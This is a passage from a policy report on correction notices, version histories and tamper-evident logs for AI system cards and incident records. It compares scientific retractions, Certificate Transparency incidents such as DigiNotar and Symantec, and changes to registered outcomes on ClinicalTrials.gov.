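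In the other three MDPI cases, the publisher replaced a peer reviewer's name with "anonymous" and left the reviews themselves unchanged. MDPI said it did this to comply with the GDPR, but it acted only after others had linked the reviewer to a review mill, a group suspected of mass-producing peer reviews. The reviewer denies having written the reviews. If that is true, the name was a false statement about a real person and MDPI had good reason to remove it, but otherwise the removal hid evidence of misconduct. MDPI could have disclosed the dispute without showing the name by leaving a tombstone that read, "We removed the reviewer's name on privacy grounds. The reviewer denies writing this report."

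Elsevier told Retraction Watch in 2024, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice", and promised to investigate the reported cases. The 2026 update lists three more Elsevier papers with silently replaced images. Elsevier retracted all three, but only 4 to 12 months after someone noticed the change. Until then, new readers saw a replacement image with no warning. The editors may have accepted the new images from the authors in good faith, but the replacements made unreliable papers look sounder than they were.

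The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that publishes conference papers, announced that the peer review for certain conferences had been compromised and urged people not to cite their papers. It also removed references from the introductions to three volumes of proceedings, and heavily rewrote one of them, without disclosing the changes. Aquarius and colleagues suspect that ACM was trying to erase citations to the conference papers.

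ACM also keeps a private archive of works that it has removed entirely from its website. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, points out that outsiders can't verify what the archive contains. The archive resembles the sealed copies proposed for sensitive parts of system cards, except that no independent party holds it. If an AI developer held its own sealed copies, outsiders would likewise have to trust the developer about what was in them.

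The most important corrections may go unannounced. Tom Heyman, who has studied correction notices in psychology journals, told Retraction Watch that silent changes often seem to have a large effect, while public notices regularly describe their changes as minor. He added that some of these "minor" changes may affect a paper's conclusions. OpenAI's changelog entry about "more detail" similarly concealed a dropped promise. Heyman suggests having peer reviewers check corrections, which they rarely do now.

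Even critics of silent changes don't want a notice for everything. The psychologist Julia Rohrer once had a journal silently add a missing middle initial to her name, and considers that "perfectly fine". She wants a complete version history and clear guidelines on which changes need a flag.

### What the notices leave out

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) writes the most widely used guidelines on retraction. Under the 2019 version, a retraction notice should link to the retracted paper and give its title, its authors and the reason for retraction, according to *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction*. Publishers that join COPE commit to following the guidelines. Nine of the ten publishers that Oppenlaender studied are members, though ACM's membership covers only 48 of its journals.

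Most retraction notices give a reason, but far fewer identify who initiated the retraction. Vuong's *The limitations of retraction notices and the heroic acts of authors* examined a random sample of 2,046 retracted papers and found that 53% of the notices didn't specify whether the authors, the editor or someone else had initiated the retraction. *Potential Issues in Mandating a Disclosure of Institutional Investigation in Retraction Notices* reports that nearly 10% gave no reason.

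Notices about errors do better. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviews retractions in medical research, excluding papers explicitly identified as misconduct. The papers' own authors initiated 40% of the retractions, and 31% of the notices didn't name an initiator. A notice that names the authors as initiators may still leave out their institution's role, because its policy can require them to request a retraction.

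In *Taking it back*, Shi, Bier and colleagues (2025) scored 768 notices from the publishers Springer and Wiley against seven criteria. Both publishers did better at making notices accessible and explaining why they had retracted a paper than at specifying which parts of it were wrong, whether an institution had investigated, and whether all the authors agreed. The raters sometimes disagreed, so small differences in the scores mean little.

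A correction notice for a system card is much more useful if it identifies which part is wrong. A notice that a 200-page card "contained errors in the evaluation section" would leave a customer unsure whether the one result they relied on was correct.

Some retraction notices are hard to find. Heibi and Peroni (2023), in *Retractions in Arts and Humanities*, studied 343 retractions and found many notices that readers could not identify or locate. Some notices also reused nearly the same text for different retractions. *A systematic review of ENT retractions* covers 225 papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, of which 191 had a formal notice. Only 44.4% of the papers had both a linked notice and a "retracted" watermark. The watermark matters because it stays on the PDF when someone saves or emails the file.

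### Databases that disagree

Many researchers find papers through a database and never visit the journal's page. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into a list of 49,924 publications. Only 3% appeared as retracted in all four sources. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the databases don't cover the same journals, and a database can't flag a paper it doesn't contain.

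Disagreements over papers that a database does contain are more informative. For 21% of the publications, at least one source marked the item as retracted while another listed it without a flag. Scopus did not flag 32% of the items it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing retraction notices with retracted papers. Of 201 items checked by hand, 59 were notices. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a later study of 11 databases and 85,392 items, counts only the items that each database covers and still reports low agreement.

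Copies kept elsewhere are even less likely to carry a warning. Bordignon (2025), in *Moving Open Repositories out of the Blind Spot*, checked 141 retracted or corrected papers in HAL, a large French repository where researchers deposit their work. HAL gave no sign that 128 of them (91%) had been retracted or corrected. Eleven had a warning in the title and two had one elsewhere, but none linked to the journal's notice. The sample is small and covers one repository. An earlier study by Bordignon looked at 1,068 papers retracted by a single journal and found only five reports of the retraction in repositories with full copies.

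Independent archives of AI documents would have the same weakness. A library that saves a system card on release day preserves evidence of what the company first published, including any wrong figures. Unless the library adds later correction notices to its copy, someone who finds that copy has no reason to doubt the figures.

### Citations after retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, ran the largest study of whether people who cite a retracted paper acknowledge the retraction. They searched the full text of about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. To allow for the delay between writing and publication, they counted a citation as coming after retraction only if the citing article appeared in a later calendar year than the retraction. This left 13,252 sentences.

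They then searched each sentence, and the five sentences on either side, for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", and checked whether the article also cited the retraction notice. They read the matches to remove false ones (such as "withdrawal symptoms") and counted 722 sentences that acknowledged the retraction, or 5.4%. If one sentence in an article acknowledged the retraction, they also counted the article's other citations of that paper. The true share could be a little higher, since an author can warn readers without using the search words.

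Famous retractions are very different, as earlier results that Hsiao and Schneider collected show:

| Retracted work | Later citations checked | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 265 papers in the medical database MEDLINE | 4,917 | 4.15% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| Two COVID-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
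| The same paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

*The Lancet* partly retracted Wakefield's paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010, amid wide publicity. These authors probably learned about the retraction from the news or from colleagues. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most disputed changes get some such publicity, but corrections to a minor model's system card or an ordinary incident record don't.

People who see a retraction notice often stop citing the paper, so the 5.4% acknowledgement rate doesn't measure how many readers the notices reached. For example, 100 researchers might plan to cite a flawed paper. If 60 see the notice and drop the citation, and two of the 40 who still cite the paper mention the retraction, the acknowledgement rate is 5%, although the notice reached 62 people.

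Retraction notices seem to reduce citations. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) compares retracted papers with others from the same journal and date, and reports that the retracted ones received significantly fewer citations after retraction. Highly cited papers lose more citations, according to a 2025 study by Memon and colleagues summarised in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). But retracted papers often continue to be cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports on a random sample of 400 papers, each retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 212 (53%) were cited in at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Most of the sampled papers had few such citations, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

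Errors can also spread through people who never cite the original. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that traced citations of one retracted paper for two generations. Among 161 articles that cited the papers citing it, 23 relied on its information without citing it directly. A notice attached to the original would not have reached anyone who read only the later papers. Similarly, readers of Our World in Data's chart of AI incidents would not see a correction to an underlying record.

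Language models can also be trained on retracted work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* compares the titles and years of 38,422 retracted papers with those in a collection of academic papers used to train models, and reports 12,651 matches. Developers who train on system cards and incident records could likewise unknowingly include outdated versions.

### Guidelines, standards and open data

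COPE's advice on timing is now clearer. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) tells editors to publish a notice as soon as they are confident that a paper is seriously flawed, and to publish an expression of concern if they need longer to decide. Under this advice, editors would have warned readers of the three Elsevier papers within weeks instead of months. AI developers could use the same kind of notice, for example by marking a test result "under review" while staff rerun the test.

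The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, has worked on getting the notices to readers. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist in its working group and Hsiao's co-author, said in 2023 that the standard covers how to display retractions and record them in metadata, so that people and software receive the information quickly and consistently. She said it doesn't address what counts as a retraction or why a journal should retract a paper. NISO had issued the guidelines by July 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024).

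Leaving out the definition was sensible, because publishers can agree on a format for notices before they agree on which changes need one. AI developers could also agree on a format before lawyers settle what "material" means.

The data has also become easier to obtain. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers for papers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free, whereas companies previously needed a licence to build the data into their products. Science Editor (2024) reports that readers may already have seen the data in Zotero, a program for organising references, and in Web of Science. Publishers and other groups are also exploring ways to send notices directly to readers, authors, repositories and archives.

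Science's system of notices handles retractions much better than corrections. Oppenlaender's extract from the Retraction Watch database contains 46,087 retractions but only 790 corrections. Ten large publishers must have issued far more corrections than that over nearly 30 years. Most changes to AI documents are more like corrections, so copying the scientific system unchanged would miss them. Rohrer has suggested alerting researchers who cite a paper that later receives a lengthy correction, as some software companies already do for retractions.

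Guillaume Cabanac, a co-author of the stealth corrections studies, wants publishers to use a blockchain so that they can't change papers unnoticed. But most authors who cite retracted papers apparently don't know about notices that are already public, and a blockchain wouldn't help them.

### Whether honest correction is punished

*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that science makes errors catastrophic because there is no normal way to update a published paper. Software companies can release patches without shocking anyone, but a scientist may have to choose between a small notice that few people see and a retraction that can damage a career. In the paper's words, "When error is catastrophic, people hide errors." On this view, a version history would encourage honesty by making corrections routine, though opponents of public histories expect the opposite.

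Citation studies give some support to each side. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier work by scientists who later had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. Citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year. This drop did not occur when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that a retraction reduced citations to a scientist's earlier work by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more citations than less distinguished ones when the retraction was for misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* also reports losses for scientists whose papers were retracted, but none for their institutions or for other scholars who had worked with them.

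The result on self-reporting is encouraging, but scientists who report their own errors may differ from those who don't. They may have made smaller mistakes, or they may already have a reputation for honesty that protects them. Citations are an incomplete measure of a career, since a scientist whose work is still cited can lose a grant or a promotion.

Scientists may fear a penalty even if it is small. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* reports on a project that invited psychologists to say publicly when they had lost confidence in their own findings. It notes that authors may avoid retraction because the public associates it with fraud. The association has some basis, since misconduct is the most common reason for retraction. The report suggests a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", for retractions that authors request themselves. It also notes that some authors who tried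 to correct their own papers faced delays and reluctance from journals.

Better notices could reduce this fear. Self-reporting can protect a scientist's reputation only if readers know who reported the error, and half of the notices in Vuong's sample omit this. Without that information, honest authors don't get the credit they deserve, and others avoid some of the blame.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of honesty. In Oppenlaender's study, retraction rates ranged from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. The difference reflects how many bad papers each publisher accepted, how hard it looked for them, and how willing it was to retract them. Ranking AI developers by corrections per system card would penalize the companies that checked their work.

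This evidence applies better to incident database editors than to AI companies. An editor's standing, like a scientist's, depends on being careful and candid. A company also has to consider how customers, investors and potential litigants would react to a corrected safety claim, which citation studies can't show.

### What a notice for an AI record should do

In the earlier example, where an employee finds a wrong refusal rate in a system card, a good notice might read, "Version 3, corrected June 12. The refusal rate in section 5.2 is 96%, not 98%, because we counted some test questions twice. Our own staff found the error. No other result is affected." Customers can then tell whether the error matters to them, and the company gets credit for finding it.

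Software needs the same information in fixed fields at a permanent address: the document and version, its status, the date, the section affected, the reason and the replacement. A short list of statuses, such as "current", "under review", "corrected", "superseded" and "withdrawn", would cover most cases. Illinois News Bureau reports that Schneider's workshops considered a similar list for scientific papers. If the AI Incident Database published these fields for every record, researchers with a two-year-old snapshot could check all their incident numbers in seconds and see which records had been substantively changed, merged or removed.

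A correction notice has to reach people who have the old version and no reason to look for a new one. An AI developer can email its business customers. It can't email everyone who downloaded a PDF, but it can put a link to the document's current status on every page. An incident database could let researchers subscribe to the records they cite and send each correction to the organisations known to republish its data.

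Publishers could also test whether the notices work. A year after correcting a widely cited figure, a developer or an incident database could count how many new articles citing the document use the old number. Hsiao and Schneider had to search about two million articles to answer that question for medicine, but a single system card might have only a few hundred citations.

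## What compulsory public logs have caught and cost

A public history only changes conduct if someone reads it and acts on what they find. Two large systems have run long enough to test both conditions. Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates, uses cryptographic proofs, and web browsers enforce it. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical studies, keeps every past version of each entry online without proofs, and readers have to notice changes themselves.

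### The attack that led to compulsory logging

Browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates. Before public logs existed, a site's owner had no list of the certificates that authorities had issued in the site's name.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the outside investigation, dates the break-in to June 17 and the first rogue certificate to July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, until someone posted the certificate publicly on August 28.

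DigiNotar couldn't rely on its own logs to find out what had happened, because most of them were on servers the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering. They identified 531 rogue certificates but warned that there could be more, since a log with no suspicious entries didn't rule them out. An AI developer that keeps the only copy of its version history on its own web server has the same weakness, even if everyone at the company is honest.

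The DigiNotar hack motivated Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Browsers then made logging compulsory in stages, on dates given in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021). On January 1, 2015, Chrome began to require logging for new "extended validation" certificates, which involve the most thorough identity checks. At first, Chrome's only penalty was to stop giving unlogged certificates their special status. Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates on April 30, 2018, and Apple did so on October 15.

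### The Symantec certificates

The first stage soon exposed a pre-certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. (A pre-certificate is a version that goes to the logs before the authority issues the real one.) Thawte, a Symantec brand, issued this pre-certificate on September 14, 2015. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported on September 18 that Google had discovered it through the logs.

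Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the five organisations affected. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, so its first report had disclosed less than 1% of the eventual total.

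Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016, or risk having Chrome show warnings to visitors. It also asked Symantec to explain why its own audit had missed so much, and to hire outside auditors to check, among other things, whether anyone could alter or delete Symantec's internal logs. Sleevi thought Google might have detected the problem sooner if the 2015 rule had covered ordinary certificates. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether in 2018, after further problems came to light.

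To catch Symantec, Google needed a searchable public list, staff who knew which certificates Google had requested, and control of a browser that Symantec's customers couldn't do without, but it didn't need a Merkle tree. Facebook also used the logs in 2016 to detect a breach of its own internal policy, according to a timeline on certificate.transparency.dev.

Ordinary audits can miss problems of this kind. SSLMate, a certificate monitoring company, describes how a researcher obtained an unauthorised certificate from the authority WoSign in 2015 by exploiting a flaw in its checks. WoSign knew but didn't tell browser makers, and the incident didn't appear in its annual audit. WoSign later promised to log all its certificates, but every major platform eventually stopped trusting it.

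### Entries that nobody noticed

Publishing an entry doesn't guarantee that the right person will see it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service that helps devices find websites. Fina did this without permission, apparently by mistake during internal tests. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service, but it didn't notice the problem for more than 18 months, until outsiders reported it.

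Cloudflare blames three failures of its own. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, its filters weren't good enough to handle the number of certificates it would have had to review, and it therefore hadn't turned on alerts for every domain. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports sent to its bug-reporting programme. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare alerted it. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

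It also considers the discovery lucky. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require logged certificates, and Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android never trusted Fina by default, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs.

The logs grow too fast for most site owners to read, so owners rely on search services. In 2018, Li and colleagues estimated that even the smallest adequate set of logs added about 28 gigabytes a day. They looked up the 1,000 most popular websites on five of these services, combined the results, and counted what each service had missed. They repeated the test on random samples of less popular sites.

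| Search service | Certificates missed, 1,000 most popular sites | Certificates missed, sites ranked 100,001 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 5.7% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.4% |
| Google | 52.3% | 8.6% |

The true rates could be higher, since a certificate that all five services missed wouldn't appear in the combined list. But popular sites can have hundreds of certificates, and all five services found the certificate of every popular site that had only one. A log of system cards would be small enough for anyone to read in full, so this problem should affect it much less.

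Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, built software that compares monitors, the services that search certificate logs, and found 14 likely flaws in six of them. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a fake certificate from its users by requesting it for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". They point out that Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for checking the monitors. Someone who relies on a single monitor to report changes to AI documents also has no mechanism for checking it.

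### How little browsers check

When a site presents its certificate, the browser looks for signed promises from logs, normally at least two, that they will include the certificate. A log typically has up to 24 hours to keep such a promise. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found no browser that then checks whether the certificate is in the log. Browser makers avoid this check partly because it is slow and partly because asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Chrome sends a random sample of promises to a Google service for checking, but only from users who have opted in.

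Treitz and Künnemann used automated proof software to work out the consequences of this omission. Without the extra checks, the system can reliably identify who is to blame for a fake certificate only if the log's operator is honest. A dishonest operator could help a dishonest authority by signing a promise to publish the fake certificate and then never publishing it. Chrome's kind of checking can remove the need to trust the operator, but an academic proposal for participants to exchange log checkpoints can't.

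Outsiders sometimes run checks that browsers skip. In the discussion thread *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), Andrew Ayer reported checking every such promise he could find in publicly logged certificates. He listed 18 from WoSign's log that had apparently been broken.

An AI developer could avoid the privacy problem by attaching the complete inclusion proof to its system card, so that readers wouldn't have to contact the log. A PDF viewer or a customer's purchasing software would still have to check the proof.

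### When the log itself breaks

On June 30, 2021, Ayer's monitor warned him that the entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log didn't match the log's signed root. He traced the fault to one entry out of more than 65 million, as he explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021). He computed the entry's correct hash, then flipped the hash's bits one at a time until he got a hash that was in the tree. A single bit was wrong, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

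DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root. Publishing a corrected root for the same entries would have looked like tampering, and nobody can find a different certificate that produces the faulty hash. DigiCert closed the log to new entries, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Seven other logs had failed earlier. None of these failures affected web users, because certificates include promises from several logs.

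DigiCert lost further logs to database failures in 2022, according to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022). Chrome retired another DigiCert log after unrecoverable errors in July 2025, according to *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025).

The proofs look the same whether the cause was an accident or fraud. In 2016 Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority, accidentally produced a split view by using the same signing key for its real log and a test log. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that browsers had to treat the conflicting signatures as "incontrovertible proof" of misbehaviour, since otherwise any dishonest operator could blame a test log. Izenpe lost its status as a log operator. In the thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), the security company Venafi linked its log's conflicting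 checkpoints to an outage at Amazon's storage service.

Ayer's strictness makes sense when browsers have plenty of other logs. It would be harsh on an AI developer whose only log broke because of a faulty disk, since readers might reasonably suspect a cover-up. A developer should therefore enter each document in at least two logs run by different organisations. If one breaks, its operator can leave the damaged log online, explain the fault and start a new one.

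### What the logs cost

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, has published the most detailed account of what the older kind of log costs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts its annual cloud bill for these logs at close to seven figures. Each log covers six months of certificates and takes up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. One test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit.

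Serving readers was a large part of the expense of running a public log. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024) describes how people trying to download a whole log would overload the database. Limiting their speed protected the database but slowed the detection of bad certificates, which is the log's purpose.

Tile-based logs avoid this problem because readers download plain files instead of querying a database. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, reports that Geomys runs such a log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth. In June 2026 the log held 314 gigabytes and sent 400 to 800 megabits per second, compared with the 1,000 to 2,000 operators had reported for older logs. Valsorda credits the tile-based design with cutting bandwidth by almost 80%. Browsers require only 99%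 availability, which one person working office hours can probably manage.

These figures also show that the log is being read. At 600 megabits per second, it sends out about 6.5 terabytes a day, or 19 times its compressed size. Nearly all of this presumably goes to software that copies the log for monitors and researchers.

Tiles don't explain all of the 100-fold difference in cost, because Let's Encrypt was paying for several logs on rented cloud machines, while Geomys runs one newer, smaller log on its own hardware. MerkleMap, a monitoring service that refuses to support the new design, disputes the original bill in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage costs $27,600 a year at Amazon's published rate, and estimates that the whole job should cost at most $200,000 on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated machines. If MerkleMap is right,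 much of the saving came from leaving the cloud.

Running a log also costs money. Porada (2019) acknowledges in *How Let's Encrypt Runs CT Logs* that Amazon and Sectigo, another certificate authority, provided a large share of the funding when Let's Encrypt started its log in 2019. Valsorda calls the list of log operators "uncomfortably short". Logs of AI documents would need far less storage and traffic, but they could easily end up depending on the AI companies in the same way.

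### What trial histories revealed

Every clinical trial is supposed to have a *primary outcome*, the main result it is designed to measure, such as deaths within a year. Researchers should choose it before they see any data, because otherwise they could try many measures and report the best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, the chance that it appears to work on at least one of ten unrelated measures is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

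ClinicalTrials.gov lets researchers update a trial's registration but keeps the earlier versions public. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2014) used these histories to determine when in a trial the primary outcome had changed.

The most thorough study is *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023). It covers all 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017, registered in ClinicalTrials.gov or a similar German registry, and published by 2022. Software downloaded every past version of each registration. Two reviewers then compared the version from the start of the trial with those from its completion, the publication of its results, and 2022. For a random sample of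 292 trials, the team also compared the latest registration with the published paper.

They called a change major if researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped it with a secondary one. Minor changes affected details such as when or how the researchers took a measurement.

| What changed | Trials checked | Any change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registration, after the trial had started | 1,746 | 23% | 8% |
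| The outcome in the paper, compared with the latest registration | 292 | 41% | 18% |
| Only the registration, so that its latest version matched the paper | 292 | 14% | 4% |
| The registration, the paper or both | 292 | 55% | 23% |

Without the old versions, researchers would have missed the changes in the third row, which affected 41 of the 161 sampled trials with any change, or about a quarter. In 8% of all the trials, someone changed the registered primary outcome after the results were published. There may be good reasons for such an edit, but it can also make a registration match a paper that departed from it.

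Only two of the 161 papers disclosed a change. One explained that the new outcome was a "more sensitive and direct measurement". The other said that the researchers would report some of the outcomes in a separate paper.

The reviewers agreed more closely when they compared versions of a registration (0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) than when they compared a registration with a paper (0.46). They settled disagreements by discussion, and the main results held up when they left out papers with no clearly stated primary outcome. The difference in agreement suggests that comparing two versions of a system card will be much easier than checking a card against a launch post or a safety framework.

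### Whether the histories changed conduct

Holst and colleagues found fewer changes to registrations in newer trials. The odds of a change were 26% lower for each later year of registration, so if trials registered in one year had a 23% chance of a change, those registered the next year would have about an 18% chance. The team suggests that public discussion of reporting practices may explain the decline.

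The older trials may have had more changes simply because they had more time to collect them. All the trials ended by 2017, so those registered in 2015 had to be short, while those registered in 2005 could run for a decade. The team also found no significant link between the year of registration and differences between the registration and the paper. If researchers had become more careful because outsiders could check on them, those differences should have declined too.

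As with corrections to scientific papers, fewer edits wouldn't necessarily mean better conduct. Registrations changed in 47% of industry-sponsored trials and 14% of other trials. Holst and colleagues think this could be because companies keep their registrations more up to date.

*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports that 104 of 212 trials switched primary outcomes between registration and report, and that 16 of those 104 (15%) justified the switch. The rate in the German sample was about 1%, but the two studies used different definitions and covered very different trials.

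So far, trial histories have mainly made the practice measurable, with little evidence that they have reduced it. None of these studies compared trials with and without public histories, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Certificate Transparency also lacks a baseline, because nobody could count bad certificates properly before the logs existed. The evidence that it changed conduct comes from individual companies. Symantec had to log everything, and WoSign lost its place in the market. DigiCert ended its customers' right to opt out of logging in June 2026 and now logs even its test certificates, according to its *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*.

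### Who could enforce a log of system cards

| | Certificate Transparency | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a reason to look | The owner of the website, who could lose visitors to an impostor | Researchers who study bias, and sometimes peer reviewers |
| What counts as a problem | A certificate that the owner didn't request | A changed outcome, which may be justified |
| Who can impose a penalty | Browser makers, by refusing certificates | Journals, by refusing papers |
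| How often anyone checks | Browsers check every certificate for signed promises | Peer reviewers check registrations in a minority of cases |

Journals have power over researchers, who need to publish. The main group of medical journal editors has a policy that authors should explain changes to a trial's registration. But checking a trial's history is slow, and at most journals it isn't anyone's job. Holst and colleagues suggest that journals assign trained staff to the task and that registries mark trials with major changes. Anyone enforcing rules on changes to system cards would likewise need a check that software can do, or people paid to do it.

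Cloud platforms that sell access to other companies' models are the closest equivalent to browsers. Before listing a new model version, a platform could automatically check that the version's system card is in a log. But the platforms have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from these models and sometimes own shares in the developers. Developers could also avoid the check by selling directly to customers. Google had a conflict too, because it made Chrome and ran many of the logs, but it had its own reasons to want fake google.com certificates stopped.

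Government agencies and other large customers could require logged system cards in their contracts. Such terms would also cover direct sales, although a developer could ignore a small customer. Regulators and the auditors that Illinois will require are slower than software, but they can judge whether a change was justified. The best arrangement is probably for platforms or customers to check that a card is in the log and for auditors to check what changed.

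A platform that refused a leading AI model would hurt the customers who depend on it. Certificate authorities have exploited a similar problem. Ayer notes that when they had to revoke large numbers of faulty certificates, they often missed the deadline or refused, partly because websites weren't ready to replace them all at once. A platform could avoid hurting customers by keeping the current model available and delaying only the developer's next version. It could also start with a mild penalty, as Chrome did in 2015. For example, it could withhold a "documented" label from models without a logged card.

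Nobody has that power over an independent incident database. But its editors depend on researchers and institutions to reuse their data, and those users could insist on numbered versions before publishing counts based on the data.

### What would show that the proofs are worth having

The Symantec and Fina discoveries needed only public lists. The proofs exposed accidents at DigiCert, Izenpe and Venafi, along with WoSign's broken promises. In none of these cases had an operator clearly rewritten its log to hide something. The record doesn't show whether the risk of being caught deterred operators or they had no interest in cheating.

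ClinicalTrials.gov publishes its version history without proofs, but many people have downloaded its data over the years. Researchers could check for rewriting by comparing those old files with the versions the registry now shows for the same dates. An unexplained difference would be direct evidence that a plain public history can change without anyone noticing. If 1,000 randomly chosen versions all matched, the true rate of altered versions would probably be below 0.3%, and proofs would look less urgent for a registry of that kind. Comparing AI companies' version pages with library copies would be more informative, since these companies have a stronger motive to alter the record.

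Another sign would be a dispute over authenticity, which the GPT-6 Astra case didn't involve. If a developer denied that a saved system card was genuine and outside archives couldn't settle the question, a log entry would clearly be useful.

An experiment could measure how much a witnessed log helps outsiders catch altered records. With the publishers' consent, researchers could randomly assign test documents to a plain version history or a witnessed log, secretly alter some old versions in each group, and count how many alterations outsiders report within a month. If outsiders caught nine out of ten in both groups, the money would be better spent on people to read the changes. The case for proofs would be strong if outsiders caught nine out of ten with the log but only two out of ten without it.

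## Which design suits which AI record

The best design for a record depends on what is most likely to go wrong with it. Two editors running an incident database may tag the wrong company by accident, but they have less to gain than a developer does from falsifying the history of their own records.

The table compares how well the five levels of record-keeping protect against seven threats. The entries for levels 4 and 5 apply to a publisher that also keeps the old texts online, since hashes alone would show only that something had changed.

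| Threat | 1. Overwriting | 2. Changelog | 3. Version history | 4. Signed versions | 5. Log that outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest slip, later fixed | Misses | Detects if listed | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Changelog omits a change | Misses | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Publisher rewrites its own history | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects if a reader kept the signed original | Detects |
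| Change reversed within hours | Misses | Detects if listed | Detects if the history keeps every version | Detects if the history keeps every version | Detects if the publisher logs before publishing |
| Text removed on privacy grounds | Misses | Detects if listed | Detects if there is a tombstone | Detects if there is a tombstone or a saved copy | Detects the removal, but not a false reason for it |
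| Flood of false entries | Misses | Detects if listed | Detects the surge | Detects the surge | Detects the surge |
| Document never published | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

None of the levels prevents any of these events. A second reader can catch slips before publication, editors can reject false submissions, and a law or contract can force a reluctant company to publish. Monitors can look for missing documents by comparing a developer's released models with its system cards, then ask about any gaps.

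Moving from a changelog to a full version history is the most valuable step, because it lets readers find omissions like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries of their framework changes. Levels 4 and 5 mainly protect against a publisher that rewrites its own history. No AI company is known to have done this, but adding the protection takes little extra work once the versions exist.

### Incident databases

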